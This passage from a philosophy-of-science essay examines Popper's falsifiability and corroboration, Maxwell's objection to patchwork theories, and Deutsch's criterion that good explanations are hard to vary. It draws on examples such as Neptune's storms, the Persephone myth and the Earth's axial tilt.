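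The third group's complication rate also needs an explanation. It was more than six percentage points higher than the first group's, although strangers prayed for both. A gap this large would arise by chance in only about one trial in forty. Charles Bethea, a cardiologist who helped to run the trial, suggested that these patients may have wondered whether they were so ill that the doctors had called in a prayer team. This excuse makes new, testable predictions. If worry caused the complications, patients who are told that they will receive prayers should be measurably more anxious than those who are not, and the news should do harm even when nobody prays. However, the excuse explains the complications by what the patients believed, and would work equally well if there were no god.

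### Is it a fault to claim less?

Bamford denies that losing content is a fault in itself. In 1679 Robert Hooke published the law that the extension of a spring is proportional to the force on it. Early in the nineteenth century, investigators discovered that many materials have an elastic limit, a stress beyond which they no longer return to their original shape. Engineers then found that the axles of railway carriages could break under loads they had once carried safely, because repeated stress weakens metal. Each discovery narrowed the range of cases in which people believed Hooke's law held, and Bamford counts each as progress. If the stronger claim was false, people lost nothing by giving up its extra content.

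Popper can reply that his rule applies to the whole system. Besides restricting Hooke's law, engineers measured the stress at which a given kind of steel stops springing back. A bar that recovered fully from a much greater stress would refute what they now believe, although Hooke's law alone permitted that recovery. Bamford grants that knowledge grew "on other fronts" while belief in the law shrank, but under Popper's rule that growth counts. A believer who says that prayer works except in trials restricts a claim as the engineers did, but has found nothing that corresponds to the elastic limit.

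The reply does not cover every case. Bamford points out that scientists sometimes remove an anomaly by correcting a mistake in their calculations, which need not make any theory forbid more. Popper's exception for single errors can be read broadly enough to include this, but it is harder to include someone who withdraws a claim. A dowser who left the barn convinced that he could not find water pipes would believe less than before, and he would be right to. The best defence of Popper is that his rule concerns hypotheses introduced to help a theory, and this dowser is not trying to help his. If he went on charging farmers for his services, he would need a hypothesis about why fields are different from the barn, and the rule would apply to that hypothesis.

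Bamford's other example comes from the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit, where at least five people died after eating bread in August 1951. Someone could protect the theory that all bread nourishes by making an exception for that one batch. Bamford notes that this need not reduce the total content, because the believer now also holds that the batch did not nourish, which the old theory denied. But the revised theory would be dangerous to believe, because it implies that bread from grain with the same disease would have been safe to eat in the next village.

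Smid contrasts this exception with the explanation that the bread contained ergot, a poisonous fungus that grows on grain. Both accounts fit the deaths, but the ergot explanation identifies what was wrong with the bread. It also rules out harmless loaves full of ergot from other villages, which nobody had yet observed. The exception for a single batch adds only one kind of potential falsifier, evidence that this batch was nourishing after all, and the villagers already knew it was not.

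## Independent tests and gods added to a tested theory

Someone who suspects that ergot caused the deaths can check this without relying on the deaths themselves, by looking for the fungus in leftover flour. Popper made this kind of check a general requirement in "The Aim of Science", a 1957 essay that forms section 15 of *Realism and the Aim of Science*. He suggested that science aims at satisfactory explanations of whatever seems to need explaining, and tried to derive his rules of method from that aim.

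Popper used "explanation" to mean a set of statements from which one can deduce that the puzzling thing happened. People usually know already that it happened, whereas the explanation is a guess, so science explains the known by the unknown. Flying saucers may be an exception, since perhaps only the reports of them need explaining.

### Why the sea is rough

Popper wanted an explanation to be true as well as to entail what it explains. Since nobody can be certain that an explanation is true, he asked at least that it not be known to be false and that there be evidence for it besides the thing it explains. "The sea is rough because the sea is rough" fails only the last of these conditions. It is circular, and Popper thought that circularity came in degrees.

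Popper illustrated nearly circular explanation with a dialogue. One speaker asks why the sea is so rough today, and the other answers that Neptune is very angry. Asked for evidence, the second speaker points to the rough sea and adds that it is always rough when Neptune is angry. The explanation is not quite circular, since Neptune's mood and the height of the waves are different things, but the waves are the only evidence for his mood. Popper found similar reasoning in the early Greek philosophers Thales, Anaximander and Anaximenes, and he thought that dissatisfaction with it had been one of the main forces in the growth of science.

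The second speaker offers a general law, that the sea is always rough when Neptune is angry. Nobody can test it, because the only way to tell that Neptune is angry is to look at the sea. If a priest claimed to read the god's mood from a sheep's liver before dawn, anyone could write down his reading and compare it with the waves that afternoon. The explanation would then have testable consequences other than today's rough sea, which is what Popper meant by independent tests.

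The rule-bound god already has independently testable consequences, since every later ship that sails without a sacrifice tests the rule again. So requiring independent tests excludes the Neptune of the dialogue but allows a god who follows a rule.

### Juicy plums and black ravens

Popper saw at once that his demand for independent tests was too easy to meet. Let *a* be "The sea is rough today", and let *b* be "These plums are juicy, and all ravens are black". Someone could offer "*a* and *b*" as an explanation of *a*. It implies *a*, and it can be tested independently by tasting the plums or looking at ravens, but it gives no reason why the sea is rough.

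To solve this problem, Popper required explanations to use universal laws, together with statements about the conditions at the time. A law about wind and waves applies everywhere and always, so people can test it in many places, and today's rough sea becomes one case of an effect that others can reproduce. The laws must also be falsifiable, which excludes the one about Neptune's anger. Popper added that an explanation is more satisfactory the more testable and better tested its laws are, which made degrees of falsifiability part of his account of good explanations.

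"All ravens are black" is itself a falsifiable universal law, however, so Popper must mean that the law has to do some work in the deduction. One can arrange that too:

1. All ravens are black.
2. If all ravens are black, the sea is rough today.
3. Therefore the sea is rough today.

Neither premise is enough to derive the conclusion on its own, so the deduction does use the law. But together the premises are logically equivalent to "The sea is rough today, and all ravens are black." Popper could object that the second premise does not describe a condition at the time, as a report of strong wind would. This objection is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about what counts as a proper premise, and that judgement does not follow from falsifiability.

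### What an addition does to the degree

The plum and raven examples show what can go wrong when someone joins statements with "and". The statement "Newton's laws hold, and a god wills them to hold" adds a god to Newton's laws in the same way.

The claim that Newton's laws hold and that a god wills them has the same potential falsifiers as Newton's laws alone, so the two are equally falsifiable. Popper allowed for such additions in section 35 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A god who merely wills the laws cannot enter science as hafnium did, because hafnium added to what the theory of the elements forbade, while adding the god rules out nothing more. But since the two versions are equally falsifiable, Popper's degrees also give no reason to remove the god.

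A testable addition, by contrast, can make a theory more falsifiable. "Newton's laws hold, and all ravens are black" forbids everything that Newton's laws forbid, and white ravens as well. "Newton's laws hold, and Neptune sends a storm on every ship that sails without a sacrifice" is also more falsifiable than Newton's laws. A physicist whose only rule was to prefer the most testable theory would have to choose the theory with Neptune over Newton's laws alone, at least until a ship sailed without a sacrifice and met no storm.

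Adding a statement to a theory with "and" never removes anything the theory forbids. The degree of falsifiability therefore cannot fall, so it can never count against an added god, however superfluous. Popper's rule on auxiliary hypotheses does slightly better, since it rejects an addition that forbids nothing new when someone introduces it to rescue a theory, but it would accept the ravens.

### Patchwork theories

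The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell (1972), in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, turned this into a general objection. Popper had tried to equate a theory's simplicity and explanatory power with its empirical content. Maxwell replied that anyone can increase a theory's content by adding testable postulates, and that this can drastically reduce its explanatory power. In his view, roughly, a theory explains more when it predicts more from fewer independent postulates.

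The objection is strong because such theories are easy to make and scientists ignore them. In *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism*, Maxwell (2005) argues that physicists keep accepting unified theories even though endlessly many disunified rivals would fit the evidence better. A physicist could make such a rival from Newton's theory by writing in the observed result as an exception wherever the theory is wrong, as with Mercury's orbit. The physicist could then add well-tested laws about things the theory does not cover, such as the boiling points of liquids. This patchwork would have fewer known failures and more successes than Newton's theory, but no physicist would publish it as an advance.

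A defender of Popper may answer that scientists do accept the conjunction of Einstein's theory and the boiling point of water, since they accept both parts, and only decline to call it one theory. This is a fair reply when the additions are known facts. It does not help when someone changes a theory's predictions for cases nobody has observed yet, as in "Newton's laws hold until the end of this year, after which Neptune doubles the weight of every ship that sails without a sacrifice". This claim fits the same past observations as Newton's laws. It is falsifiable, and its degree of falsifiability is non-comparable with theirs, because each forbids something next year that the other permits.

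Maxwell concludes that physicists assume, without being able to test it, that no seriously disunified theory is true of the universe. In research, physicists who prefer unified theories may only be deciding what to test first, which requires no belief about the universe. This objection to Maxwell is less convincing for engineers, who design ships without allowing for the possibility that Neptune will change the ships' weight next January.

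If physics may rest on an untestable assumption, a believer may ask why it should not rest on a god. Maxwell considered a similar challenge in 1972, using a story from Scientology. In the story, people were once gods who grew bored, created the universe to amuse themselves and forgot who they were. Therapy could restore their powers. Maxwell could not show in advance that the aims of physics were more rational. He thought only the enormous apparent success of physics justified preferring it, and that if people came out of therapy able to move the planets by thinking, physics would begin to look silly.

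Believing in a god doesn't help a physicist choose which theories to try, because a god could will untidy laws as easily as tidy ones. If the believer says that the god prefers unified laws, that belief favors the same theories as Maxwell's assumption, which doesn't require a god.

### Passing the new tests

Popper called this trick a "trivial stratagem" in chapter 10 of *Conjectures and Refutations*. Anyone can make an ad hoc theory independently testable by attaching some fantastic prediction to it, perhaps one borrowed from a science-fiction writer. He therefore required a good theory to pass some of its new tests. He credited the philosopher Jerzy Giedymin with a general principle behind this requirement, that scientific method must not let scientists win against nature whatever happens.

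Popper's former assistant Joseph Agassi rejected the requirement as a leftover from the belief that science verifies theories, and Popper admitted that there might be "a whiff of verification" in it. He also didn't apply it strictly. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a theory of how atoms exchange energy with light, and an experiment by Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger refuted it almost at once. Popper still thought it might almost rank with Bohr's 1913 theory of the hydrogen atom as an intellectual achievement. A fantastic prediction that fails its first test has the same record, so Popper must have admired something other than the theory's test results.

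### A score for corroboration

Popper also tried to express a theory's success in tests as a number, which he called its degree of corroboration. He insisted that this number was not a probability. In his example, someone throws a die where we can't see it. Learning that an even number came up raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. This evidence supports "six" and undermines "not six", although "not six" is still twice as probable.

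For a theory *x* and evidence *y*, the simplest of his formulas is

C(*x*, *y*) = [p(*y* given *x*) − p(*y*)] / [p(*y* given *x*) − p(*x* and *y*) + p(*y*)].

The numerator is the amount by which the theory raises the probability of the evidence. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. The result is −1 if the evidence refutes the theory and 0 if the evidence is unrelated to it.

Suppose that a theory *T* implies *y*, so that p(*y* given *T*) is 1, and that before the test p(*y*) = 0.1 and p(*T*) = 0.05. Suppose also that someone gives the added god an even chance of existing if *T* is true, so that p(*T* and god) = 0.025. Then:

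- For *T* alone, C = (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.05 + 0.1) = 0.9 / 1.05 ≈ 0.857.
- For *T* and the god, C = (1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.025 + 0.1) = 0.9 / 1.075 ≈ 0.837.

Adding the god lowers the theory's corroboration score. Popper intended this, because he thought it wrong to say that a theory with an unconfirmed addition is always as well confirmed as the theory alone. An earlier, more complicated version of his formula gives the same order, with about 0.839 for *T* and 0.823 for *T* with the god. Corroboration can therefore count against an idle god, while the degree of falsifiability never does.

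It does not count against a lucky patchwork. Let the addition be "The next toss of this coin will land heads", which also has an even chance. Before the toss, *T* with this addition has the same score as *T* with the god. Afterwards the scores separate:

| Theory | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* alone | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| *T* and the god | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
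| *T* and "heads" | 0.837 | 0.927 | −1 |

So half the time, the best-corroborated theory is physics combined with a correct prediction of a coin toss. The result is more absurd with more tosses. If 1,024 priests each add a different prediction of ten tosses to *T*, exactly one will be right, and his version will score more than 0.999.

Popper warned that the formula measures corroboration only when *y* reports the results of sincere attempts to refute the theory, and that nobody can completely formalise what makes an attempt sincere. This requirement excludes a priest who looks only for favourable cases. But the coin toss was a sincere test of the priest's claim about how the coin would land, and the claim had a good chance of failing.

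The formula also gives lower scores to additions that Popper would have welcomed. "Newton's laws hold everywhere" is a stronger claim than "Newton's laws hold in the solar system", so it is less probable, and evidence from the solar system alone gives it a lower score. Among statements that imply *y*, *y* itself gets the highest score from the evidence *y*, which is 0.9 here. So if the evidence is that the sea is rough, "The sea is rough" scores higher than every theory that implies it. Popper can reply that no further evidence will ever raise *y* above 0.9, whereas *T* can in principle reach 0.95. A bold theory can reach a higher score, but it has to pass more tests to do so.

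### When both probabilities are zero

The god's penalty came from the difference between 0.05 and 0.025. Popper held that every universal law has a logical probability of zero. If *T* is such a law, *T* with the god also has probability zero, and both scores are

(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0 + 0.1) = 0.9 / 1.1 ≈ 0.818.

The penalty for adding a god disappears when the theory is a universal law, which Popper held to have zero probability. He had designed his rules of probability so that p(*y* given *x*) has a definite value even when p(*x*) is zero, and he noticed that for universal theories his corroboration measure reduces to a simpler measure of explanatory power. He saw no reason why a theory with an idle addition should have less explanatory power than the theory alone, since both fully explain the evidence, so the formula no longer distinguishes them. The lucky coin toss still raises the score,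 however. After heads, *T* with the toss scores about 0.905, while *T* alone scores 0.818.

*Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) argues that if universal statements have zero probability relative to any evidence we might have, the measure is inapplicable, and that Popper's definition of testability by logical content has a similar problem. Whether the measure gives equal scores or none, it gives no reason to prefer Newton's laws alone to Newton's laws with a god added.

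One way to avoid the problem is to deny that laws have zero probability. In *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, Contessa challenges two of the three assumptions behind what he takes to be Popper's main argument that they do. Rowbottom (2006), in *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws*, replies that the case against identifying confirmation with probability requires only that some laws have zero probability relative to any finite evidence, and gives an example from Newtonian mechanics. The dispute bears directly on the added-god example, which adds a god to Newton's laws.

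Giving the theory a small positive probability would restore very little of the penalty for adding the god. If p(*T*) is one in a billion and the god halves it, the two scores first differ in the tenth decimal place. Anyone who thinks the god is a serious flaw in the theory needs a better reason than this small difference.

### Testing the parts

The coin toss looks much less impressive when scored separately, because heads then corroborates only the statement about the coin, to a degree of 0.5, and *T* stays at 0.857.

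Popper defended this sort of division against the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that our statements about the world can be tested only together. Logicians can show that one axiom of a system is independent of the others by describing a case in which the others hold and that one fails. An observation can show the same kind of independence between parts of a theory. If someone finds a white raven while the planets go on moving as Newton predicted, the statement "Newton's laws hold, and all ravens are black" is false, and the claim about ravens is obviously the part to discard.

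Maxwell proposed a related test for idle additions to a theory. Under it, a hypothesis is empirical only if it belongs to some falsifiable theory that would forbid less without it. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background against which everything moves, but his theory forbids exactly as much without it. Absolute space therefore fails the test, and the added god fails for the same reason.

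The claim that Neptune sends a storm against every ship that sails without a sacrifice is testable, because a calm voyage without a sacrifice would refute it. The same voyage would refute the claim "A storm strikes every ship that sails without a sacrifice", which doesn't mention Neptune. Neptune makes the claim a myth but adds nothing testable to it.

But this test excludes too much. One could remove electrons from physics and keep only a list of the observations that physics forbids. The list would forbid just as much as before without implying that electrons exist, so the test, taken literally, makes electrons as idle as absolute space. The obvious difference is that Newton's laws are as short without the god as with him, whereas physics without electrons would be an endless list. Using the test sensibly therefore requires judging the simplicity of what remains, which Maxwell said falsifiability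 could not measure.

Testing the parts of a theory separately has the opposite difficulty, because the parts of a good theory together forbid things that no part forbids alone. Newton's laws of motion permit a planet to move in a square if suitable forces push it round the corners. His law of gravitation gives the strength of one force but not how bodies respond to it. Only the two together, with a list of the bodies nearby, forbid a square orbit. A claim about planets and a claim about ravens forbid nothing together that they don't forbid separately, and the same is true of Newton's laws and the claim that a god wills them.

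That looks like the missing distinction, but it depends on how someone divides the theory. "Newton's laws hold, and all ravens are black" is equivalent to this pair:

- All ravens are black.
- If all ravens are black, Newton's laws hold.

The first statement forbids only ravens that are not black. The second forbids nothing by itself, because no observation can establish that all ravens are black. Together they forbid a square orbit, even though the orbits of planets do not depend on the colour of ravens.

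In a footnote, Popper objected to measuring simplicity by counting hypotheses, much as Maxwell later did. Anyone can write a whole theory as one sentence or, it seems, split it into as many independent axioms as they like. Popper added that the axioms might not be "organic", a term from the Warsaw school of logic for an axiom that contains no smaller theorem. The second statement above contains "Newton's laws hold", which is a theorem of the system, so a rule requiring organic axioms would forbid it. Someone could still invent a word, say "ravonian", for a world with Newton's laws and only black ravens, and offer the single axiom "The world is ravonian". To reject this axiom, one has to say that "ravonian" is an artificial word and "mass" is not, which most people would accept, though not on the basis of logic alone.

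### A unifying idea

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper said that a new theory should start from a "simple, new, and powerful, unifying idea" that connects things nobody had connected before, as gravitational attraction connected planets and apples. No list of prohibitions provides such an idea. Maxwell points out that this requirement is new. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper had identified simplicity with falsifiability, so demanding a simple theory meant demanding a testable one.

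"Everything happens because Zeus wills it" can seem to meet the new requirement better than physics does, because it is simple and connects planets, apples, ravens and storms. Popper admitted that his requirement was a bit vague, and taken literally it might allow this explanation.

Newton's theory connects falling apples to the moon's orbit, so measuring one lets people calculate something about the other. An apple near the ground falls about 4.9 metres in the first second. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the moon should fall 1/3,600 as far. That is about 1.4 millimetres in a second, measured from the straight line it would otherwise follow, which agrees with its observed orbit. Adding that Zeus wills both the moon's motion and the colour of ravens doesn't let anyone calculate anything about the moon from the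 colour of ravens.

Maxwell more recently described a unified theory as one in which the same laws apply to all the phenomena it covers. A patchwork theory of ravens and planets fails this requirement because each would need separate laws, and so does a theory that makes an exception for Mercury's motion. A theory with an added god who wills the same laws everywhere still meets it. The objection to the god is instead that he adds nothing to the theory's predictions.

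### Depth

Popper returned to the question in "The Aim of Science", where he discussed the depth of theories. He thought that a deep theory needs rich content and also a certain "coherence or compactness" in what it describes. He could measure content, at least for some pairs of theories, but he wrote that coherence resists exhaustive logical analysis, though it guides scientists' intuitions. He came to treat depth as a stimulus to the imagination and judged theories by their content and tests. If depth does nothing more, however, it doesn't exclude the added claim about ravens, which adds content and passes its tests.

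Popper did find one condition that is enough to show depth: a more universal theory explains an older one and corrects it at the same time. Kepler's third law states that if *d* is a planet's average distance from the sun and *t* is the length of its year, *d*³/*t*² is the same for every planet. Newton's theory, leaving aside the pull of the planets on one another and using suitable units, implies instead that

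*d*³/*t*² = mass of the sun + mass of the planet.

Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so its ratio of distance cubed to period squared should be about 0.1 per cent higher than a very light planet's. Newton's theory therefore shows that Kepler's law is nearly right, and shows where it is wrong and by how much. Joining Kepler's law to Galileo's law of falling bodies with "and" would have corrected neither. Popper argued that a theory that corrects the law it explains cannot be circular, because it contradicts that law.

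The added god repeats Newton's laws and corrects nothing. A god who pushes Mercury just fast enough to match the astronomers' figures corrects Newton for only one planet, whereas Einstein's theory corrects the orbits of all of them. Neither god meets Popper's condition. This is the most exact reason "The Aim of Science" gives for calling them shallow, but it doesn't prove that they are, because Popper thought a theory could be deep without meeting the condition. He believed, for example, that the electromagnetic theory of light was deeper than Fresnel's, although it did not correct Fresnel's in this way.

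Popper denied that any explanation is final, though believers often offer the added god as one. In a note at the end of the *Principia*, Newton credited God with arranging the sun and planets, but wrote that he had not found the cause of gravity and would not make one up. By Popper's account, one may still ask why a god would will gravity to weaken with the square of the distance rather than the cube. A believer who could deduce both the inverse-square law and another, untested law from something about the god would have begun to explain gravity.

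## Explanations whose details can be changed at will

Someone who explains gravity by saying that a god willed it to weaken with the square of the distance could explain weakening with the cube in the same way. In *The Reach of Explanations*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) argued that the main fault of myths, whether or not they can be tested, is that their details can be changed this freely.

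Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, agrees with Popper on most questions about science, including that theories must be testable. But he points out that people made testable predictions long before there was science. Prophets made them, and so do gamblers who feel lucky. Some such predictions regularly come true. Someone who has watched a conjurer's sawing trick many times can predict that the person in the box will come out unharmed, without knowing how the trick works. Deutsch thinks science looks for explanations, meaning statements of what is there and how it brings about what people observe.

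### A kilogram of grass

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch considered the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. The theory is easy to test, but he expected that nobody ever would, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. Infinitely many theories like it agree with everything observed so far, and nobody has time to test them all.

The theory gives no reason for the amount either. In *Good Explanations Are Hard to Vary*, a podcast by Naval (2021), Brett Hall, explaining Deutsch's ideas, remarked that if a kilogram of grass fails to cure a cold, the theory's supporter can suggest 1.1 kilograms. Each version is falsifiable, and the supporter may honestly give it up when it fails. But after twenty failed doses, he will have learned nothing about colds except that those doses didn't cure them.

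Bad explanations can sometimes be useful, so Deutsch went too far when he later wrote that they are "equally useless whether they are testable or not". In 1763 the English clergyman Edward Stone reported treating about fifty feverish people with powdered willow bark, partly because willows grow in damp places, where fevers are common, and he thought remedies often lie near the causes of a disease. This was a bad explanation, but the bark contains a chemical relative of aspirin, and his patients improved. Stone also had a better reason, stronger than any offered for grass: willow bark tastes bitter, like the Peruvian bark that physicians already gave for fevers.

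### Persephone and the tilted Earth

Unlike the grass cure, a myth offers an explanation. Deutsch's example is the Greek story of why winter comes every year. Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnapped Persephone, the goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, the goddess of the earth and agriculture, negotiated her release, but Persephone had to marry Hades and eat a magic seed that compels her to visit him once a year. While she is away, Demeter is sad and commands the world to turn cold, so nothing grows.

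If Demeter's sadness chills the whole world, winter must come everywhere at once. But Australia has summer during the Greek winter. The ancient Greeks did not know this, yet their story ruled it out, so the story was falsifiable and is false.

Suppose a traveller had told the Greeks that Australia has its summer during their winter. A storyteller could have answered that Demeter drives the warmth away only from her own surroundings, and that it goes south. Deutsch made up this excuse to show how easily the story can be changed. But by Popper's rule on auxiliary hypotheses it is quite a good excuse, because it forbids something the old story required, a winter in both hemispheres at once. It would even pass an independent test, since a storyteller who had heard only about Australia could correctly predict that Chile also has its summer in December.

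The storyteller could have changed the myth to fit almost any other news just as easily, because nothing about winter requires details such as the marriage contract or the magic seed. In Norse mythology, the god Freyr fights the forces of cold and darkness, and the weather depends on who is winning. Deutsch also invented a version in which Persephone escaped from Hades and takes revenge every spring by filling his caverns with cool air, which pushes hot air up into the human world and causes summer. This version gives nearly the opposite account of what happened, but it fits the same observations as the original, and the Australian summer refutes it too. With slight changes, the story could explain seasons that came once a week.

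The true explanation is that the Earth's axis leans about 23.4 degrees from the upright, relative to the plane of its orbit. The axis points in the same direction all year, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. Sunlight that arrives at a low angle spreads over more ground and heats it less. Athens lies 38 degrees north of the equator, so the noon sun there stands at these heights above the horizon:

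- Midsummer: 90 − 38 + 23.4 = 75.4 degrees.
- Midwinter: 90 − 38 − 23.4 = 28.6 degrees.

If we ignore the atmosphere, the sunlight on each square metre of level ground is proportional to the sine of the sun's angle above the horizon. At noon in Athens, that sine is about 0.97 in midsummer and 0.48 in midwinter, so the ground receives about twice as much sunlight in midsummer.

Every part of the axial-tilt explanation of the seasons is necessary. The moon could not take the sun's place, because it does not heat the Earth and its position in the sky does not repeat once a year. People can check at any time of year that a surface facing a fire warms up more than one turned away from it, and that a spinning body's axis keeps pointing the same way. If explorers had found that both hemispheres have winter at the same time, astronomers could not have saved the theory by choosing another angle, because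 no tilt would produce that result.

Deutsch imagines an ancient astronomer who dislikes what the tilt theory implies about unknown lands and so adds an exception. In the known world the seasons come when the theory predicts, and everywhere else they come at those same times. This version fits everything the astronomer has seen and is just as testable as the original. But sunlight and geometry work the same way everywhere, so if the tilt does not cause the seasons abroad, it does not cause them in Greece either. The astronomer can still predict the seasons in Greece but can no longer explain them. Unlike Popper's degrees of falsifiability, this argument gives a reason to rank Newton's laws above a version that expires at the end of the year.

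Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary "while still accounting for what it purports to account for", and bad if it is easy to vary in this sense. The condition is necessary because anyone can change a theory's details if the new version doesn't have to explain what the original did. Deutsch prefers to call myths unscientific even when they make testable predictions, but he says the word doesn't matter as long as nobody thinks a myth is worthwhile just because it is testable.

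### Refutation by a better explanation

Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, explained how a test depends on rival explanations. He called an explanation bad, or worse than a rival, to the extent that:

1. it seems not to account for what it is meant to explain;
2. it seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good; or
3. someone could easily adapt it to account for anything.

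On this view, a failed prediction only makes a theory problematic. To refute the theory, people also need a good rival that explains the same things and the new result. When neutrinos seemed to break a prediction of relativity by travelling faster than light, nobody found a good explanation involving new laws of physics. The only good explanation was a badly attached optical cable, so relativity survived. Deutsch deals with Duhem's problem of which assumption to blame in the same way, since investigators seldom have even two good explanations to choose between.

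A Greek who sailed to Australia would therefore have found a problem for the story of Persephone, but would also have needed something like the tilt theory to refute it.

On Deutsch's account, observations can also refute a theory that forbids nothing. The priest's theory that Neptune sends storms when he is angry, for example, permits any weather. Suppose that a meteorologist uses measurements of air pressure to explain why storms will come on certain days, and is repeatedly right. The priest has made no false prediction, but unlike the meteorologist, he can't explain why the storms came on those days. His explanation is now bad by the first criterion on the list, so the storms have refuted it. Deutsch developed this argument for theories in quantum physics on which every possible result of a measurement happens.

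Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, objects that the first mark is circular, because "account for" seems to mean the same as "explain". If a theory implies that every possible result happens, it implies the result that the observers saw, and Bradley asks why that doesn't explain it. The question is hard in quantum physics but easier with the priest, whose claim never implied that a storm would come on any particular day. Still, Bradley is right that people need some idea of what explaining is before they can use the criterion.

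### Neptune's sacrifice and the added god

The criterion excludes explanations that invoke a god who follows fixed rules. "Neptune sends a storm on every ship that sails without a sacrifice" makes a definite prediction, but nothing about storms requires Neptune. The ghosts of drowned sailors would explain them equally well, and the ghosts could demand songs instead of sacrifices.

Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, asked whether falsifiable theories about gods, demons and ghosts should count as scientific, and found it unclear how far Popper's degrees of falsifiability exclude them. He distinguished between a theory's internal and external variability. Internal variability is how much people can change the theory without changing its predictions, for instance by replacing Neptune with ghosts. External variability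 is how much they have to change it to fit new data. For example, if a ship has a calm voyage without a sacrifice to Neptune, the priest only has to add that Neptune spares ships with red sails.

The claim still fails without Neptune. "A storm strikes every ship that sails without a sacrifice" is a prediction without an explanation, like the grass cure. The criterion excludes both versions because nothing connects sacrifices with storms, not because one of them mentions a god.

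Suppose the rule worked anyway, and every ship that skipped the sacrifice for a hundred years met a storm. Sailors would be wise to sacrifice, and scientists would have a remarkable pattern to explain. Deutsch holds that whenever a rule of thumb works, there is an explanation of why, even if nobody knows it. Neptune would remain a bad explanation until somebody could say why he wants sacrifices and how he causes the storms.

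Deutsch's criterion favors Newton's laws alone over the laws plus a god who wills them, because superfluous features make an explanation bad. Popper's degrees gave no reason for that preference. Someone could replace the god with two gods, or with one who regrets the laws, without changing how any planet moves. Deutsch makes the same point about the feelings of a sun god. They are irrelevant if geometry explains winter, and no story about them will correct the geometry if it is wrong.

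A believer may answer that the god explains why there are any laws, which Newton's theory is not meant to explain. The god is then not superfluous. But a god who can will anything would account equally well for an inverse-cube law, so this explanation is bad by the third mark on Deutsch's list.

### Measuring variation

There is no agreed measure of how hard an explanation is to vary. Elton points out that enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other, so all explanations are equally variable unless someone restricts which changes count. He suggests measuring internal variability by how many different models fit the data equally well, and external variability by the length of the shortest computer program that turns the old model into one that fits the new data. The number of models is hard to find in practice, and no general method can calculate the length of the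 shortest program.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a paper about explaining how neural networks work, propose a formula. They score an explanation *E* by

hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*),

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that *E* gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) measures how complex *E* is. An explanation counts as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, which means roughly that no small edit improves its score.

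The rule-bound claim is simpler and no less accurate without Neptune, so the version with Neptune is not at a maximum. Deutsch would agree. But if every ship that skipped the sacrifice really did meet a storm, the rule without Neptune might well be at a maximum even though it explains nothing, because the formula favors accurate summaries as well as explanations.

Without a measure of how hard an explanation is to vary, someone has to judge it. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, a blog post, objects that "hard to vary" then means only that the judge cannot see how to change the explanation without breaking it. Deutsch concedes he has no precise criteria, and he thinks nobody can define "explanation" unambiguously, because people keep inventing new kinds, as Darwin did. He thinks this does little harm, since scientists who disagree can pursue different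 projects. That is a good answer for scientists deciding what to work on, but it would not persuade a priest who finds his own myth hard to vary.

A better answer for the priest is that anyone who produces a variant that works equally well has shown that an explanation is easy to vary, and everyone can inspect the variant. Deutsch did this with Persephone's revenge. Failing to find a variant proves much less, because somebody may find one later. People can therefore only presume that an explanation is hard to vary, much as they can refute a law but not prove it.

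### Adjustable constants

Scientific theories also contain quantities that people can adjust. Elton gives the example of the angle of the Earth's tilt, but changing this angle changes other predictions too. It is half the difference between the sun's midsummer and midwinter noon heights in Athens, and it puts the Arctic Circle at 90 − 23.4 = 66.6 degrees north. Someone who raised the tilt to 30 degrees to explain a harsh winter would put the midwinter noon sun over Athens almost seven degrees too low. The length of Demeter's sadness is also a single adjustable quantity, so counting such quantities would not separate the two theories. But a storyteller can change how long she is sad without getting anything else wrong.

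In 1894 Asaph Hall tried to save Newton's theory by adjusting a constant. He suggested that gravity weakens with the distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which would have accounted for Mercury's unexplained motion. But the same power has to apply to the moon, and within about ten years Ernest Brown had calculated the moon's orbit precisely enough to rule out Hall's figure.

### Rigidity that comes from other knowledge

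The details of the tilt theory are hard to change only for people who know some mechanics and optics. Copernicus supposed that a body travelling round the sun would turn to keep the same side towards it, like a horse on a carousel. He therefore had to give the Earth an extra yearly motion to keep its axis pointing in one direction. He made the period of that motion slightly different from a year to account for a slow drift in the dates at which the sun reaches the same stars. This part of his explanation was adjustable. Later mechanics showed that a spinning body keeps its direction without help, which made the extra motion unnecessary.

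Deutsch accepts that the quality of an explanation depends on what else people know at the time, and that a good explanation may be less true than a bad one. The criterion is therefore a guide to which theories deserve attention now, and a theory's standing can change when people learn something about another subject.

A theologian could make a similar argument for the Persephone myth. The gods in a developed religion appear in many stories, so a priest can't replace Hades with Freyr, who has no place in the other Greek myths. If a large body of accepted physics can make the details of the tilt theory hard to change, perhaps a large body of accepted theology can do the same for the myth.

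Deutsch would reply that the details of the myth have almost no connection with those of the seasons. Even if the other stories settle who married Persephone, they don't determine when winter comes in Chile. He also argues that people who accept a theory on authority would have accepted a range of different theories on the same authority. A priest's refusal to change a sacred text doesn't make the text hard to vary as an explanation of winter.

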